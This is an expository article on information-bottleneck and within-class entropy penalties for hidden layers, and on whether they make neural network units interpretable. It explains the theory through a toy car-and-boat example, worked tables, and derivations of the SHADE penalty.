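# Information-bottleneck penalties on hidden layers and the interpretability of neural networks

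## What the penalties ask of a network, and what "interpretable" can mean

An information-bottleneck penalty is an extra term in a neural network's training objective that pushes the inner layers to keep the information that identifies an input's class and discard the rest. In a network that sorts photographs by the animal in them, the information to discard includes the lighting, pose and scenery. Researchers first adopted such penalties to make classifiers more accurate on inputs outside the training data. Some have since proposed them, or similar methods, to make the inside of a network easier for people to understand. Studies measure the information a penalty removes in bits, a well-defined unit, but they measure interpretability in at least four different ways.

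### Layers, units and the training loss

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In a deep neural network classifier, the input X, such as the pixel values of an image, passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the list before it, and the last layer gives a probability for every class. The layers in between are the hidden layers. Z denotes the values that a hidden layer computes for one input, called its hidden representation, and Z_i denotes a single entry, called a unit. In convolutional networks, which are common for images, a unit usually means a whole filter, a small pattern detector that scans the image and returns a map of where it found a match.

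Training feeds the network labelled examples and adjusts its weights in small steps to lower a number called the loss. With a penalty, the loss has two parts:

loss = classification error + β × penalty

The classification error is usually the cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability the network gave to the correct class). The penalty is any other quantity the designer wants to keep small, and β, which is zero or more, sets how much it counts. At β = 0 the network trains on the classification error alone. The penalties discussed here act on Z, the values the network computes, rather than on the size of the weights, as the much older weight decay does. Training reaches a compromise between keeping whatever helps to identify the class and reducing whatever the penalty measures.

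### Counting the information in a layer

Suppose we have eight equally likely images, one for each combination of vehicle type (car or boat), vehicle colour (red or blue) and background (light or dark). The class Y is the vehicle type, so colour and background give no information about it.

Entropy measures the uncertainty about a variable before seeing it. For a variable with possible values x, it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. Eight equally likely images have an entropy of 8 × ⅛ × 3 = 3 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of them. The class alone has an entropy of 1 bit.

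Now suppose a hidden layer keeps all the information about the image. It has three on/off units. Z₁ is on for cars, Z₂ for red paint, and Z₃ for a light background. Every image produces a different pattern, so H(Z) = 3 bits.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains once another variable is known, averaged over that variable's values. If the image shows a car, four equally likely patterns of Z remain possible, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. The same is true for boats, so H(Z|Y) = 2 bits. This is the within-class entropy, which the penalties try to lower. H(Y|Z), the class uncertainty, is the uncertainty about the class that remains after seeing the layer. Here it is zero, because Z₁ determines the class. Minimizing the classification error pushes H(Y|Z) down.

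Mutual information, I(Z;Y), is the drop in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other. Learning the class Y reduces uncertainty about the layer Z by H(Z) − H(Z|Y) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Learning Z reduces uncertainty about Y by H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The two reductions are always equal, and they are zero exactly when the variables are independent.

The data-processing inequality states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. A hidden layer gets information about the class only through the image, so I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Y), and it can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next. If a layer dropped Z₁ and kept colour and background, later layers could not tell cars from boats.

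A representation Z is a sufficient statistic for Y when it keeps all the information X carries about Y, that is, when I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). The keep-everything layer is sufficient, but Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) point out in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that the raw image is too, so sufficiency alone is a weak requirement. A minimal sufficient statistic is one that can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. For the eight images, it is Z₁ alone, which keeps 1 bit and discards the 2 within-class bits.

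### From the bottleneck to SHADE

The principle behind the penalties is older than modern deep learning. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, began from a gap in information theory, which measures how much a message carries and leaves open which part of it matters. The standard theory of lossy compression required an engineer to supply a distortion function, a rule for how bad each error is, and choosing that rule already amounts to choosing the important features. Their way out was to name a second variable and to count as relevant whatever helps to predict it. A transcript of speech has far lower entropy than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, yet it keeps all the words. If the aim were to identify the speaker, different information in the same recording would be relevant. In the notation used here, they looked for the representation Z that minimises

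I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

so that Z holds little about the input and much about the label. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy trace the same optimisation problem to work by Witsenhausen and Wyner in 1975, who used it for another purpose.

In this theory, "relevant" means relevant to the label someone chose, Y, regardless of what a person would find meaningful in the picture. Colour is irrelevant in the eight images because Y is the type of vehicle. If Y were the colour of the paint, that would be the only relevant information.

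*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) applied the idea to deep networks. It treated the layers as a chain of representations, each of which should hold as much information as possible about Y and as little as possible about the layer before it. The proposal was theoretical and included no experiments. Later work claimed that ordinary training compresses the input in this way without any penalty, but the claim did not hold in general. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe experiments in which networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative value, classified about as well without a compression phase. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviewed the conflicting measurements and concluded that requiring a *minimal* sufficient statistic appears unnecessary. A network may therefore classify well while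 keeping a lot of information irrelevant to Y, so anyone who wants to remove that information has a reason to add an explicit penalty.

Such a penalty was difficult to compute because mutual information is hard to estimate for images and large layers. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) made the layer noisy, so that each image maps to a cloud of points instead of a single point, and replaced both information terms with computable bounds. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the test error of a small network fell from 1.38% to 1.13%. Once β rose above roughly 0.01, however, the error increased sharply, because Z then held less than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits about the image, too little to tell ten digits apart. In this paper, as in the loss above, β multiplies the information to be removed, so a larger value compresses more. In the 1999 formula,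 β multiplies the information to be kept, so a larger value compresses less.

A more selective penalty followed in 2018, when Blot, Robert and colleagues (2018), in *SHADE*, started from an identity that holds for any network without noise, provided the inputs are discrete:

I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + H(Z|Y)

For the keep-everything layer, this gives 3 = 1 + 2. The bottleneck penalty penalizes all 3 bits, including the one the classifier needs, so Blot and colleagues warned that it may conflict with reducing the classification error. SHADE, short for "Shannon decay", penalizes only the 2 within-class bits at every layer, using a variance as a stand-in for the entropy. Its purpose was to improve classification, especially when there are few training images, which is a separate matter from whether people can read the resulting units.

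### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Geiger distinguishes information-theoretic analyses, which can help explain neural networks to machine-learning experts, from interpretability in the usual sense, which aims to explain a network and its decisions to an end user through pictures, rules or other things a person can grasp. Even within this usual sense, studies of penalties and hidden units use "interpretable" in four different ways.

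In the most literal sense, a unit is interpretable if it matches something people already have a word for. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled images in which people had marked objects, object parts, materials, textures and other visual concepts. They then scored each unit by how well its active regions overlapped the marked ones, and measured a layer's interpretability by the number of distinct concepts its units matched. As Bau and colleagues acknowledge, a unit scores badly if it tracks a familiar concept missing from the collection. A unit may also track something consistent for which no word exists, and the method gives it no credit for this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and adds that concepts "need not admit a natural human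 description".

Other studies ask only whether a unit responds to one class. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, use an index that compares a unit's average activity on its favourite class, μ_max, with its average activity on all the others, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The index is 0 for a unit that is equally active on every class and 1 for a unit that responds to a single class. A unit with an average of 3 on cars and 1 on boats scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. This sense of "interpretable" seems close to what a within-class penalty rewards, but with more than two classes a unit can fully satisfy the penalty and still score low on the index. Blot and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects wheels, which both cars and trucks have. If the classes are car, truck and boat, and the unit is always on for cars and trucks and always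 off for boats, its within-class entropy is zero, the best possible value, but its selectivity is only (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.33. In their view, a single unit signals a pattern, and only a combination of units determines the class.

In a stricter sense, a network is interpretable if its units are trained to represent named concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one hidden layer so that each unit predicts a human-annotated concept, and the rest of the network uses only that layer. For X-rays of arthritic knees, the concepts included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only an image artefact can change that unit's value by hand, which changes the predicted severity. But the correction may affect more than the concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) object in *There Was Never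 a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a unit can predict its concept perfectly and still carry much other information, in the worst case the whole input.

Suppose a unit named "red" takes the value 0.90 for a red car on a light background and 0.95 for a red car on a dark one. A person would read both values as red, but later layers can also use the difference to infer the background, and a person who overwrites the value erases both pieces of information. This is concept leakage. Penalties on concept layers, including the one that Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) propose in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, are meant to remove it. These penalties define relevant information by concepts that a person has named, rather than by the class label alone.

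In the last sense, a network is interpretable if a person can tell which information it used. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information*, argue that the ordinary information bottleneck "lacks interpretability", because what it extracts can be any opaque function of the input. They put a separate bottleneck on each input feature and raise β step by step. If the features of the eight images were vehicle, colour and background, the network would drop the bits about colour and background first, and would keep the single bit about the vehicle until the penalty outweighed its benefit to the prediction. This shows a person which features the prediction depends on. The layers before and after the bottlenecks can still be as complicated as in any other network, and their units need not have a meaning that a person could recognise.

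A good result in one of these senses does not imply a good result in the others. The eight images are an example of this for the first two senses. The table includes a fourth unit in addition to the three in the keep-everything layer. This unit is on for red vehicles against a light background and for blue vehicles against a dark one.

| Unit | On for | Within-class entropy | Class selectivity | Matches a labelled concept |
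|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z₁ | cars | 0 bits | 1 | yes |
| Z₂ | red paint | 1 bit | 0 | yes |
| Z₃ | light background | 1 bit | 0 | yes |
| Mixed unit | red on light, blue on dark | 1 bit | 0 | no |

Z₂ is as readable as a unit can be, yet a within-class penalty favours removing it. The penalty also does not distinguish Z₂ from the mixed unit. If the mixed unit replaces Z₂, the layer still identifies every image, because the mixed unit and the background together determine the colour. H(Z) stays at 3 bits, I(Z;Y) at 1 and H(Z|Y) at 2, and the within-class entropies of the single units still add up to 2. Any penalty built from these quantities alone therefore gives the two layers the same score, although a person would find the layer with Z₂ plainly easier to read.

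Bau and colleagues demonstrated the same gap in a working network. They rotated a late layer of AlexNet, an image classifier they had trained to recognise scenes, so that each of its 256 units became a random mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts that units matched fell by 80%. The rotated layer could still classify exactly as well as before, because the next layer can undo the rotation. They concluded that interpretability "must be measured separately" from the ability to tell classes apart.

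Accuracy therefore cannot replace any of the four measures, even though papers on penalties report it most readily. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of how interpretable vision models are to people, found no correlation between interpretability and task performance on any benchmark it examined. The strongest predictor of interpretability was locality, meaning how tightly a feature's activity concentrates in a part of the image. Entropy and mutual information, as defined above, depend only on how probable each value of Z is, not on where in the image the activity falls.

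## Theory: within-class entropy, the information bottleneck and sufficient statistics

SHADE is based on an identity for networks without noise, I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + H(Z|Y). A more general identity, which also holds for noisy networks, relates the within-class penalties to the original information bottleneck and shows which image attributes these penalties remove.

### Splitting the information in a layer

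The chain rule of mutual information allows one to count the information from two sources in either order. Applied to what a layer Z holds about the image and its label together, it gives

I(X,Y;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z|X) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

Here I(X;Z|Y) is the information that Z carries about the image beyond its class. The term I(Y;Z|X) is zero, because the network computes Z from the image alone, and anyone who already has the image learns nothing more about its label from a hidden layer. What remains is

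I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

Substituting this into the bottleneck objective of 1999 gives

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z|Y) − (β − 1) I(Z;Y)

The two sides are equal for every representation, so whatever minimises one minimises the other. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, trained networks on the right-hand side and preferred it because within-class information cannot fall below zero, so its size measures how many superfluous bits are left. By contrast, the ideal value of the total, I(X;Z), is I(X;Y), which is unknown in advance for real images. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same form to networks whose units communicate in pulses.

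Within-class information and within-class entropy are related by I(X;Z|Y) = H(Z|Y) − H(Z|X,Y). If the inputs are discrete and the network adds no noise, the input determines Z, so the last term is zero and the two quantities are equal. If the network adds noise, the entropy includes that noise as well. Kirsch, Lyle and Gal (2020), in *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks*, also studied the deterministic information bottleneck, which penalises H(Z) instead of I(X;Z). They showed that it has the same minimisers as H(Y|Z) + β′ H(Z|Y) for a suitable weight β′. These two terms, class uncertainty and within-class entropy, are the ones SHADE is designed to reduce.

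The eight images of cars and boats show what each quantity penalizes. The last column gives the bottleneck objective at β = 2; lower values are better.

| What the layer keeps | Total entropy (bits) | Information about the class (bits) | Within-class entropy (bits) | Bottleneck objective, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class and colour | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Class only | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Colour and background only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

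A penalty on total entropy is 2 bits both for a layer that keeps class and colour and for one that keeps colour and background, although the second does not distinguish cars from boats. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, give a general construction of such pairs as part of an argument for using two penalties at once. A penalty on within-class entropy is 1 bit for the layer that keeps class and colour, 2 bits for the one that keeps colour and background, and zero for a layer that keeps only the class.

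This bears on the warning by Blot and colleagues that the bottleneck penalty conflicts with classification. Take the loss in the form "classification error plus weighted penalty", and suppose that the later layers make the best possible use of Z, so that the cross-entropy equals H(Y|Z). Amjad and Geiger (2019), in *Class-Conditional Compression and Disentanglement*, show that minimising H(Y|Z) + β I(X;Z) is then the same as minimising H(Y|Z) + β′ I(X;Z|Y), with

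β′ = β / (1 − β)

for β below 1. A weight of 0.2 on the total does the same work as a weight of 0.25 on the within-class part, and 0.9 does the same work as 9. So up to a change of weight the two penalties are one.

The two penalties favor different layers once β exceeds 1. For the eight images, a layer that keeps only the class has no class uncertainty and 1 bit of total information, so its loss with a penalty on total information is β. A layer that outputs the same value for every image has 1 bit of class uncertainty and no information, so its loss is 1, which is lower when β exceeds 1. With a within-class penalty, the class-only layer has zero loss at any weight, and the constant layer always has a loss of 1 bit. In exact theory, then, the conflict that Blot and colleagues describe occurs only at large weights. But their claim is about training by gradient steps, where they expect a penalty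 on H(Z|Y) to preserve class information better, and we can't settle that with this calculation.

The argument for penalising any of this information is based on accuracy. *The Role of Mutual Information in Variational Classifiers* (Vera, Rey Vega and Piantanida, 2021) bounds the gap between a classifier's loss on its training examples and its loss on new ones, for classifiers with noisy layers. With high probability, the gap is at most of the order of √I(X;Z) · log(n)/√n, where n is the number of training examples. A ten-class problem has at most 3.3 bits of class information, so if I(X;Z) is large, nearly all of it is within-class information. The bound does not show whether a person can understand the information left after the penalty.

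### What a minimal sufficient statistic discards

For a fixed problem, the representation that the penalties aim at is the list of class probabilities for each input, p(Y|X). *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) proves that this list is a minimal sufficient statistic, and *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (2026) states the same for much more general kinds of variable. This representation gives two inputs the same code exactly when they have the same class probabilities.

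All four car images have probability 1 of being a car, so the minimal representation gives them the same code and discards their colour and background. If the labels are clean and there are ten classes, it has at most ten codes, however varied the images. In the classifier that sorts photographs by animal, a layer with this minimal representation would output the same values for a sleeping puppy and an old dog leaping. Someone inspecting the layer could read off only the predicted class, not the breed, the pose or the snow in the background, which they might want to see to check the decision.

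Blot and colleagues regard this loss as the aim. Their measure of invariance is how hard it is to tell which image produced a given code, and for a network without noise it is tied to within-class entropy:

H(Z|Y) = H(X|Y) − H(X|Z,Y)

For the class-only layer, knowing that the class is car leaves four possible images, or 2 bits of uncertainty. Seeing Z as well leaves the same four, so the difference is zero. A designer who penalises H(Z|Y) does not need to list the changes in lighting or pose that the network should ignore, because the labels determine which changes those are.

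Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, proved a general version. They call a variable N a nuisance if it affects the input but is independent of the label, as paint colour is in the eight images. For a sufficient representation,

I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y)

N is independent of Y, so conditioning on Y cannot reduce the information Z holds about N, and I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;N|Y). N affects Z only through the image, so I(Z;N|Y) ≤ I(X;Z|Y), which for a sufficient representation is the right-hand side above. For the layer that keeps class and colour, the bound is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, and the layer does hold 1 bit about colour. For the class-only layer, the bound is zero, so it holds no information about colour, background or any other nuisance, including those nobody has identified. Among sufficient representations, the minimal ones are the least sensitive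 to nuisances.

This removal does not hurt prediction, because dropping a redundant factor compresses a representation without losing information about the target (*Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, 2025). But it makes the representation much harder to inspect, because it removes most of the colours, textures and scenes that a person could match to units.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), a paper on recognising inputs unlike the training data, argues that supervised learning tends towards the minimal sufficient statistic under idealised conditions, but that networks with many spare parameters and no regularisation may never reach it.

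Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, found that when each input has a single correct label, adjusting the penalty's weight does not control how many visible attributes a layer keeps. Copying the label is then optimal for every weight from 0 to 1. For the eight images, a layer that keeps class and colour ties with the class-only layer at weight zero and does worse at any positive weight, however small, so raising the weight does not remove colour gradually.

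Kolchinsky and colleagues also showed that solutions which keep less than the full class information can be trivial. One such solution outputs the label with some fixed probability and a zero otherwise, and by the bottleneck's standard it is as good as any more sophisticated compression. These results hold approximately when the labels are slightly noisy. Kolchinsky and colleagues proposed a modified objective that can reach every level of compression, but it controls only how much information is kept. If it is set to keep 1 bit beyond the class, nothing in the objective favours colour over background.

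All these results describe exact optima. A real network stops training short of them, and the penalty weight then does affect how much within-class information is left.

If the labels contain errors, a within-class penalty can also remove information needed to predict the label. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) proves that, with noisy labels, even the ideal representation must keep some bits about the input beyond the label. Suppose the people who labelled the eight images got every red vehicle right but mislabelled blue vehicles a quarter of the time. The probability that the label is "car" is now 1 for red cars, 0.75 for blue cars, 0.25 for blue boats and 0 for red boats. Because these four probabilities differ, the minimal sufficient statistic must keep both vehicle and colour, which takes 2 bits. Colour is now relevant because it affects how likely the label is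 to be wrong.

Of those 2 bits, about 0.59 are information about the label and 1.41 are within-class entropy. Dropping colour would remove 0.86 bits of within-class entropy and 0.14 bits of label information. This lowers the loss H(Y|Z) + β′ H(Z|Y) when β′ exceeds about 0.16, so above that value the penalty removes information the network could have used to predict the label.

Which attributes a person can still find in a compressed layer depends on the loss as well as on the labels. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) defines a representation as sufficient for a given loss if later layers can use it to make the best possible decisions under that loss. If the loss counts only wrong labels, the best guess for each of the eight images is its vehicle type, with or without noise, so 1 bit is enough. Cross-entropy also requires accurate probabilities, so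 the representation must include colour as well.

### Why layer-wide entropy cannot prefer readable units

In the layer that keeps everything, swapping the colour unit for a mixed one left the entropies unchanged, because entropy depends on how probable the codes are and ignores what the codes look like. If g is any one-to-one relabelling of the codes, then g(z) has the same probability as z within every class, and so

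H(g(Z)|Y) = H(Z|Y)

The same holds for I(Z;Y) and I(X;Z). *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) gives this invariance as one reason to measure layers by mutual information, since it allows comparison between layers that encode the same thing differently. The invariance is a drawback for anyone who wants readable units.

A layer that keeps only class and colour in two on/off units has four codes, which can be assigned to red cars, blue cars, red boats and blue boats in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. In each assignment, a unit encodes the class, the colour or their XOR ("exclusive or"), which here is on when the input is a car or red but not both. The two units encode class and colour in 8 assignments, class and XOR in another 8, and colour and XOR in the remaining 8. All 24 have 2 bits of entropy, made up of 1 bit of class information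 and 1 bit of within-class entropy. A penalty on the whole layer is therefore the same for all 24, although only the 8 that encode class and colour have two units that a person would recognise.

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, raised the same objection for classification. They said a good representation should inform about the class, be compressed, permit a simple decision rule, and withstand small disturbances of the input. They then built pairs of small networks with identical bottleneck scores. In one pair, thresholding one network's output at one half gives the class, but the other's output interleaves the classes and needs a more elaborate rule. In another pair, one network misclassifies a slightly noisy input that the other classifies correctly. The bottleneck objective measures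 the first two properties but not the last two, nor does it measure how readable the representation is to people.

### Adding up single units

Penalties such as SHADE do not compute the entropy of the whole layer. They add up a term for each unit, and the sum does depend on how the layer writes its information down. To see why, apply the chain rule for entropy to the units in order:

H(Z|Y) = H(Z₁|Y) + H(Z₂|Z₁,Y) + H(Z₃|Z₁,Z₂,Y) + …

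Knowing earlier units can only reduce the uncertainty about later ones, so each term is at most H(Z_i|Y). The shortfall is the information that each unit shares with the units before it, given the class. Adding up the shortfalls gives

Σ H(Z_i|Y) = H(Z|Y) + TC(Z|Y)

TC is the total correlation, which measures in bits how much a set of variables depend on one another. Here it is computed within each class, so it is zero exactly when the units are independent given the class. Blot and colleagues use only the fact that the sum of the units' conditional entropies is at least H(Z|Y), so reducing the sum also limits the layer's within-class entropy. The difference between the sum and H(Z|Y) is TC, which is the interesting part for readability.

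Take two ways of coding class and colour, both with 1 bit of within-class entropy for the layer:

| Units | Within-class entropy of each unit (bits) | Sum | Dependence given the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class, colour | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Class XOR colour, colour | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |

Within a class, each unit in the second layer is on half the time. But among cars, the XOR unit is on exactly when the car is blue, so the two units carry the same bit. The unit-wise sum counts that bit twice, so it is lower for the layer with separate units for class and colour.

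Amjad and Geiger derived the same quantity differently in their 2019 draft. They bounded I(X;Z|Y) by treating the units as independent within each class, and found that training on this bound adds the total correlation TC(Z|Y) to the penalty. If the total correlation reaches zero, the best classifier on top of the layer is a naive Bayes classifier, which takes each unit's evidence for each class separately and multiplies the results.

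That would make inspection easier, since one could state what each unit contributes without mentioning the others. A naive Bayes classifier is always right in the layer with class and colour units. In the layer with XOR and colour units it can only guess, since neither unit alone carries any information about the class. The equivalence holds only if each unit's distribution can be fitted without restriction, and it can fail if the designer assumes a particular shape, such as a bell curve. The draft proposes experiments but does not report any.

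The unit-wise sum is conditioned on the class, whereas disentanglement, an older idea, requires units to be independent outright. Two units that both track the class, perhaps one for wheels and one for headlights, share 1 bit and would count as entangled. Within a class both are constant, so they add nothing to the unit-wise sum. Several units may therefore respond to the same class, as long as the variation within the class is not spread over many of them.

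The count of 24 codes shows the first of three remaining limits. The within-class entropies of the units sum to 1 bit in the 8 layers with class and colour units. They also sum to 1 bit in the 8 layers with class and XOR units, because the XOR unit, like the colour unit, has 1 bit of entropy given the class. Only the 8 layers with colour and XOR units have a sum of 2 bits. The unit-wise penalty thus favours layers that separate the class from everything else, but it does not distinguish between ways of encoding the rest. As a result, half of the layers it rates best contain an XOR unit, which does not match any familiar concept.

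Independence between units is also a doubtful guide to whether people can understand them. Amjad and Geiger point out in their 2018 paper that people easily understand both the size and the weight of an object, although the two are strongly related. Heavy cars tend to be large, for example, so a penalty on dependence between units would favor one blended "bulk" unit over separate units for size and weight.

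The last and most serious limit is that the penalty favours units that never change, because they have zero entropy. The layer (class, colour) has a sum of 1 bit and the layer (class, constant) has a sum of zero, so switching off the colour unit lowers the penalty. Only the classification error counteracts this, and it does not protect information irrelevant to the label. The pressure to switch units off grows with the width of the layer. If a hundred units all copy the colour, the layer's within-class entropy is still 1 bit, but the unit-wise sum is 100 bits. Training may therefore leave a few cleanly separated units among many dead ones.

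### Continuous values and infinite information

The arithmetic so far treats two codes as either equal or different, which causes trouble in real networks, where hidden units output decimal numbers. Suppose a single unit outputs 1 for cars and 0 for boats, plus 0.001 times the number of the image, from 1 to 8. The values form two tight groups, one per class. But all eight values are different, so the exact entropy is 3 bits in total and 2 bits within the class, the same as for a layer that keeps everything. The within-class entropy stays at 2 bits however small the factor is, and drops to 0 only when the factor is exactly zero.

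Amjad and Geiger proved in 2018 that, for any finite set of inputs, the bottleneck objective of a network without noise is constant except for sudden jumps, so it gives gradient training no slope to follow. For continuous inputs and several common activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh, I(X;Z) is infinite for almost every setting of the weights. This is possible because a real number has infinitely many digits, and a network without noise can encode an entire image in the later ones. Since I(Z;Y) is never more than H(Y), the infinite part falls entirely within I(X;Z|Y), so penalizing only that term does not avoid the problem.

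Other groups found the same fault while studying whether ordinary training compresses the input. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, noted that earlier measurements were finite only because the researchers had sorted each unit's values into bins before counting. The bins are not part of the network, and different bins give different measurements.

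Saxe and colleagues calculated the binned information exactly for a model with one hidden tanh unit, whose output stays between −1 and 1. As the weight grows, the information first rises and then falls towards about 1 bit, because nearly every input ends up in one of the two extreme bins. With a ReLU unit, whose output has no upper limit, the information only rises. Geiger illustrates the same effect with 512 data points in four well-separated class clusters. Bins that each hold one cluster give an estimate of 2 bits, much larger bins give about zero, and very small ones give close to 9 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 512.

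In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) concluded that binned estimates track clustering, the degree to which inputs of the same class land close together. Their remedy was to add actual noise to the network, in the form of a small random number added to the output of every hidden unit. Two images whose values differ by much less than the noise are then practically indistinguishable, so the information falls smoothly as the clusters tighten. In the single-unit example, noise with a typical size of 0.1 would hide the traces of 0.001, and the within-class information would be close to zero, consistent with the visible clustering.

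Goldfeld and colleagues found that low levels of the noise did little harm on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The network averaged 50 validation errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05. It averaged 51 errors at 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5.

Kirsch and colleagues identified a related problem with training on entropy directly. For continuous variables, entropy is usually replaced by differential entropy, which uses densities instead of probabilities and has no lower limit. Halving all of a unit's values lowers its differential entropy by exactly 1 bit, and the next layer can undo the halving by doubling its weights. A network can therefore drive the penalty towards minus infinity without discarding any information. In a toy experiment, Kirsch and colleagues lowered the entropy of a noise-free layer without affecting the training error, until the computer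 ran out of numerical precision. When they added noise, lowering the entropy raised the error, as expected if the network is losing information. They recommend Gaussian noise of variance 1/(2πe), about 0.06, because its differential entropy is zero, which keeps the noisy layer's entropy from going negative.

Theorists disagree about how much of the original principle remains after these repairs. Amjad and Geiger argued in 2018 that the good results of bottleneck training must come from the added noise, the built-in decision rules and the replacement objectives, and that it may be better to design penalties for the desired properties directly. Kirsch and colleagues take a more favourable view. They found that, with added noise, simple penalties on the activations of a standard image classifier traded compression against prediction roughly as expected from the theory. *A Generalized Information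 Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the infinities as technical artefacts and bases the compression term on synergy, the information that several input features give only in combination. In the new objective, an infinite value indicates perfect synergy.

The disagreement matters less for interpretability than it may seem, because both sides penalise geometry. In a noisy network, within-class information measures how widely the inputs of one class are spread relative to the noise. This is also why SHADE can use a variance in place of an entropy.

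Noise weakens the invariance to relabelling, because a code that scatters neighbouring inputs is now worse than one that keeps them together. But if the noise is equally strong in every direction, rotating the layer still leaves all its information quantities unchanged. A layer-wide penalty with such noise therefore gives the same score to the readable layer in the rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues and to its rotated, less readable copy.

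Whether a unit-wise penalty does better depends on its formula. If one unit encodes the class and another the colour, each as 0 or 1, their within-class variances are 0 and 0.25. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes each unit an even blend of class and colour, with a variance of 0.125. The sum is still 0.25, because a rotation never changes the sum of the variances. A penalty that simply adds up within-class variances therefore can't distinguish readable units from blended ones, and neither can the layer-wide entropy.

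Kirsch and colleagues bound H(Z|Y) by summing ½ log(2πe × variance) over the units. Because of the logarithm, this sum favours keeping class and colour in separate units. With their recommended noise, it is about 1.20 bits for the separate units and 1.65 bits for the blends.

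## How the penalties are built

Within-class entropy, H(Z|Y), is easy to calculate for eight toy images but nearly impossible to calculate for a real network during training. Designers therefore replace it with a quantity they can compute from a small batch of images, and their choice determines which layers get a low penalty. SHADE uses a variance, REVE uses a fitted probability model, and a more recent proposal uses two distances to reference distributions.

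### SHADE, step by step

Blot and colleagues began with a weighted sum of the within-class entropies of all the hidden layers. In a network without noise, this entropy never rises from one layer to the next, so a penalty on an early layer also limits the later ones. They gave every layer the same weight because this worked better in their experiments than penalising the last layer alone. Within each layer, they replaced the entropy H(Z|Y) with the sum of H(Z_i|Y) over the units, which is at least as large. H(Z_i|Y) then has to be estimated separately for each unit.

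That quantity is an average of one entropy per class, and a training step uses only a mini-batch, the few images the network processes before it adjusts its weights. Blot and colleagues trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with batches of 16 images, so each batch had no images from at least 984 classes. Entropy estimates are also poor for the classes that do appear. With K samples, the error shrinks roughly as (log K)²/K, compared with 1/K for a variance. Most estimators sort the values into bins, and nobody can choose the bins in advance, because a unit's values shift during training.

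Blot and colleagues get around the division by class with an assumption about what a unit does. A ReLU unit computes a number called the pre-activation and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. They treat such a unit as a detector for some pattern and introduce a binary variable B, which is 1 if the pattern is present in the image and 0 if it is absent. In this part of the argument, Z_i stands for the pre-activation. They assume that the class affects the image through the pattern and the image affects the unit:

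Y → B → X → Z_i

The derivation also assumes that the unit carries as much information about the class as about the pattern, I(Z_i;Y) = I(Z_i;B). Subtracting each side from H(Z_i) gives H(Z_i|Y) = H(Z_i|B). The batch now splits into two groups, pattern present and pattern absent, regardless of the number of classes.

The next step removes the bins. Of all distributions with a given variance, the bell curve (Gaussian) has the highest entropy, so

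H(Z_i|B) ≤ ½ log(2πe × Var(Z_i|B))

The right-hand side depends only on a variance. Because the logarithm increases with its argument, Blot and colleagues drop it and penalise the variance itself.

To compute the variance around each group's mean, they need to know which group an image belongs to. They use a soft assignment that grows with the pre-activation z:

p(B=1|z) = 1 − exp(−ReLU(z))

A negative value counts as entirely "absent", a value of 0.5 as 39% "present", and a value of 2 as 86% "present". The other functions tried gave similar results.

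The group means, μ₀ for "absent" and μ₁ for "present", are moving averages that start at −1 and 1. After each batch, the new mean is 0.8 times the old one plus 0.2 times the batch's average, with each image weighted by its share of the group. The training step treats both means as constants. The penalty is then

SHADE = Σ [ p(B=0|z) (z − μ₀)² + p(B=1|z) (z − μ₁)² ]

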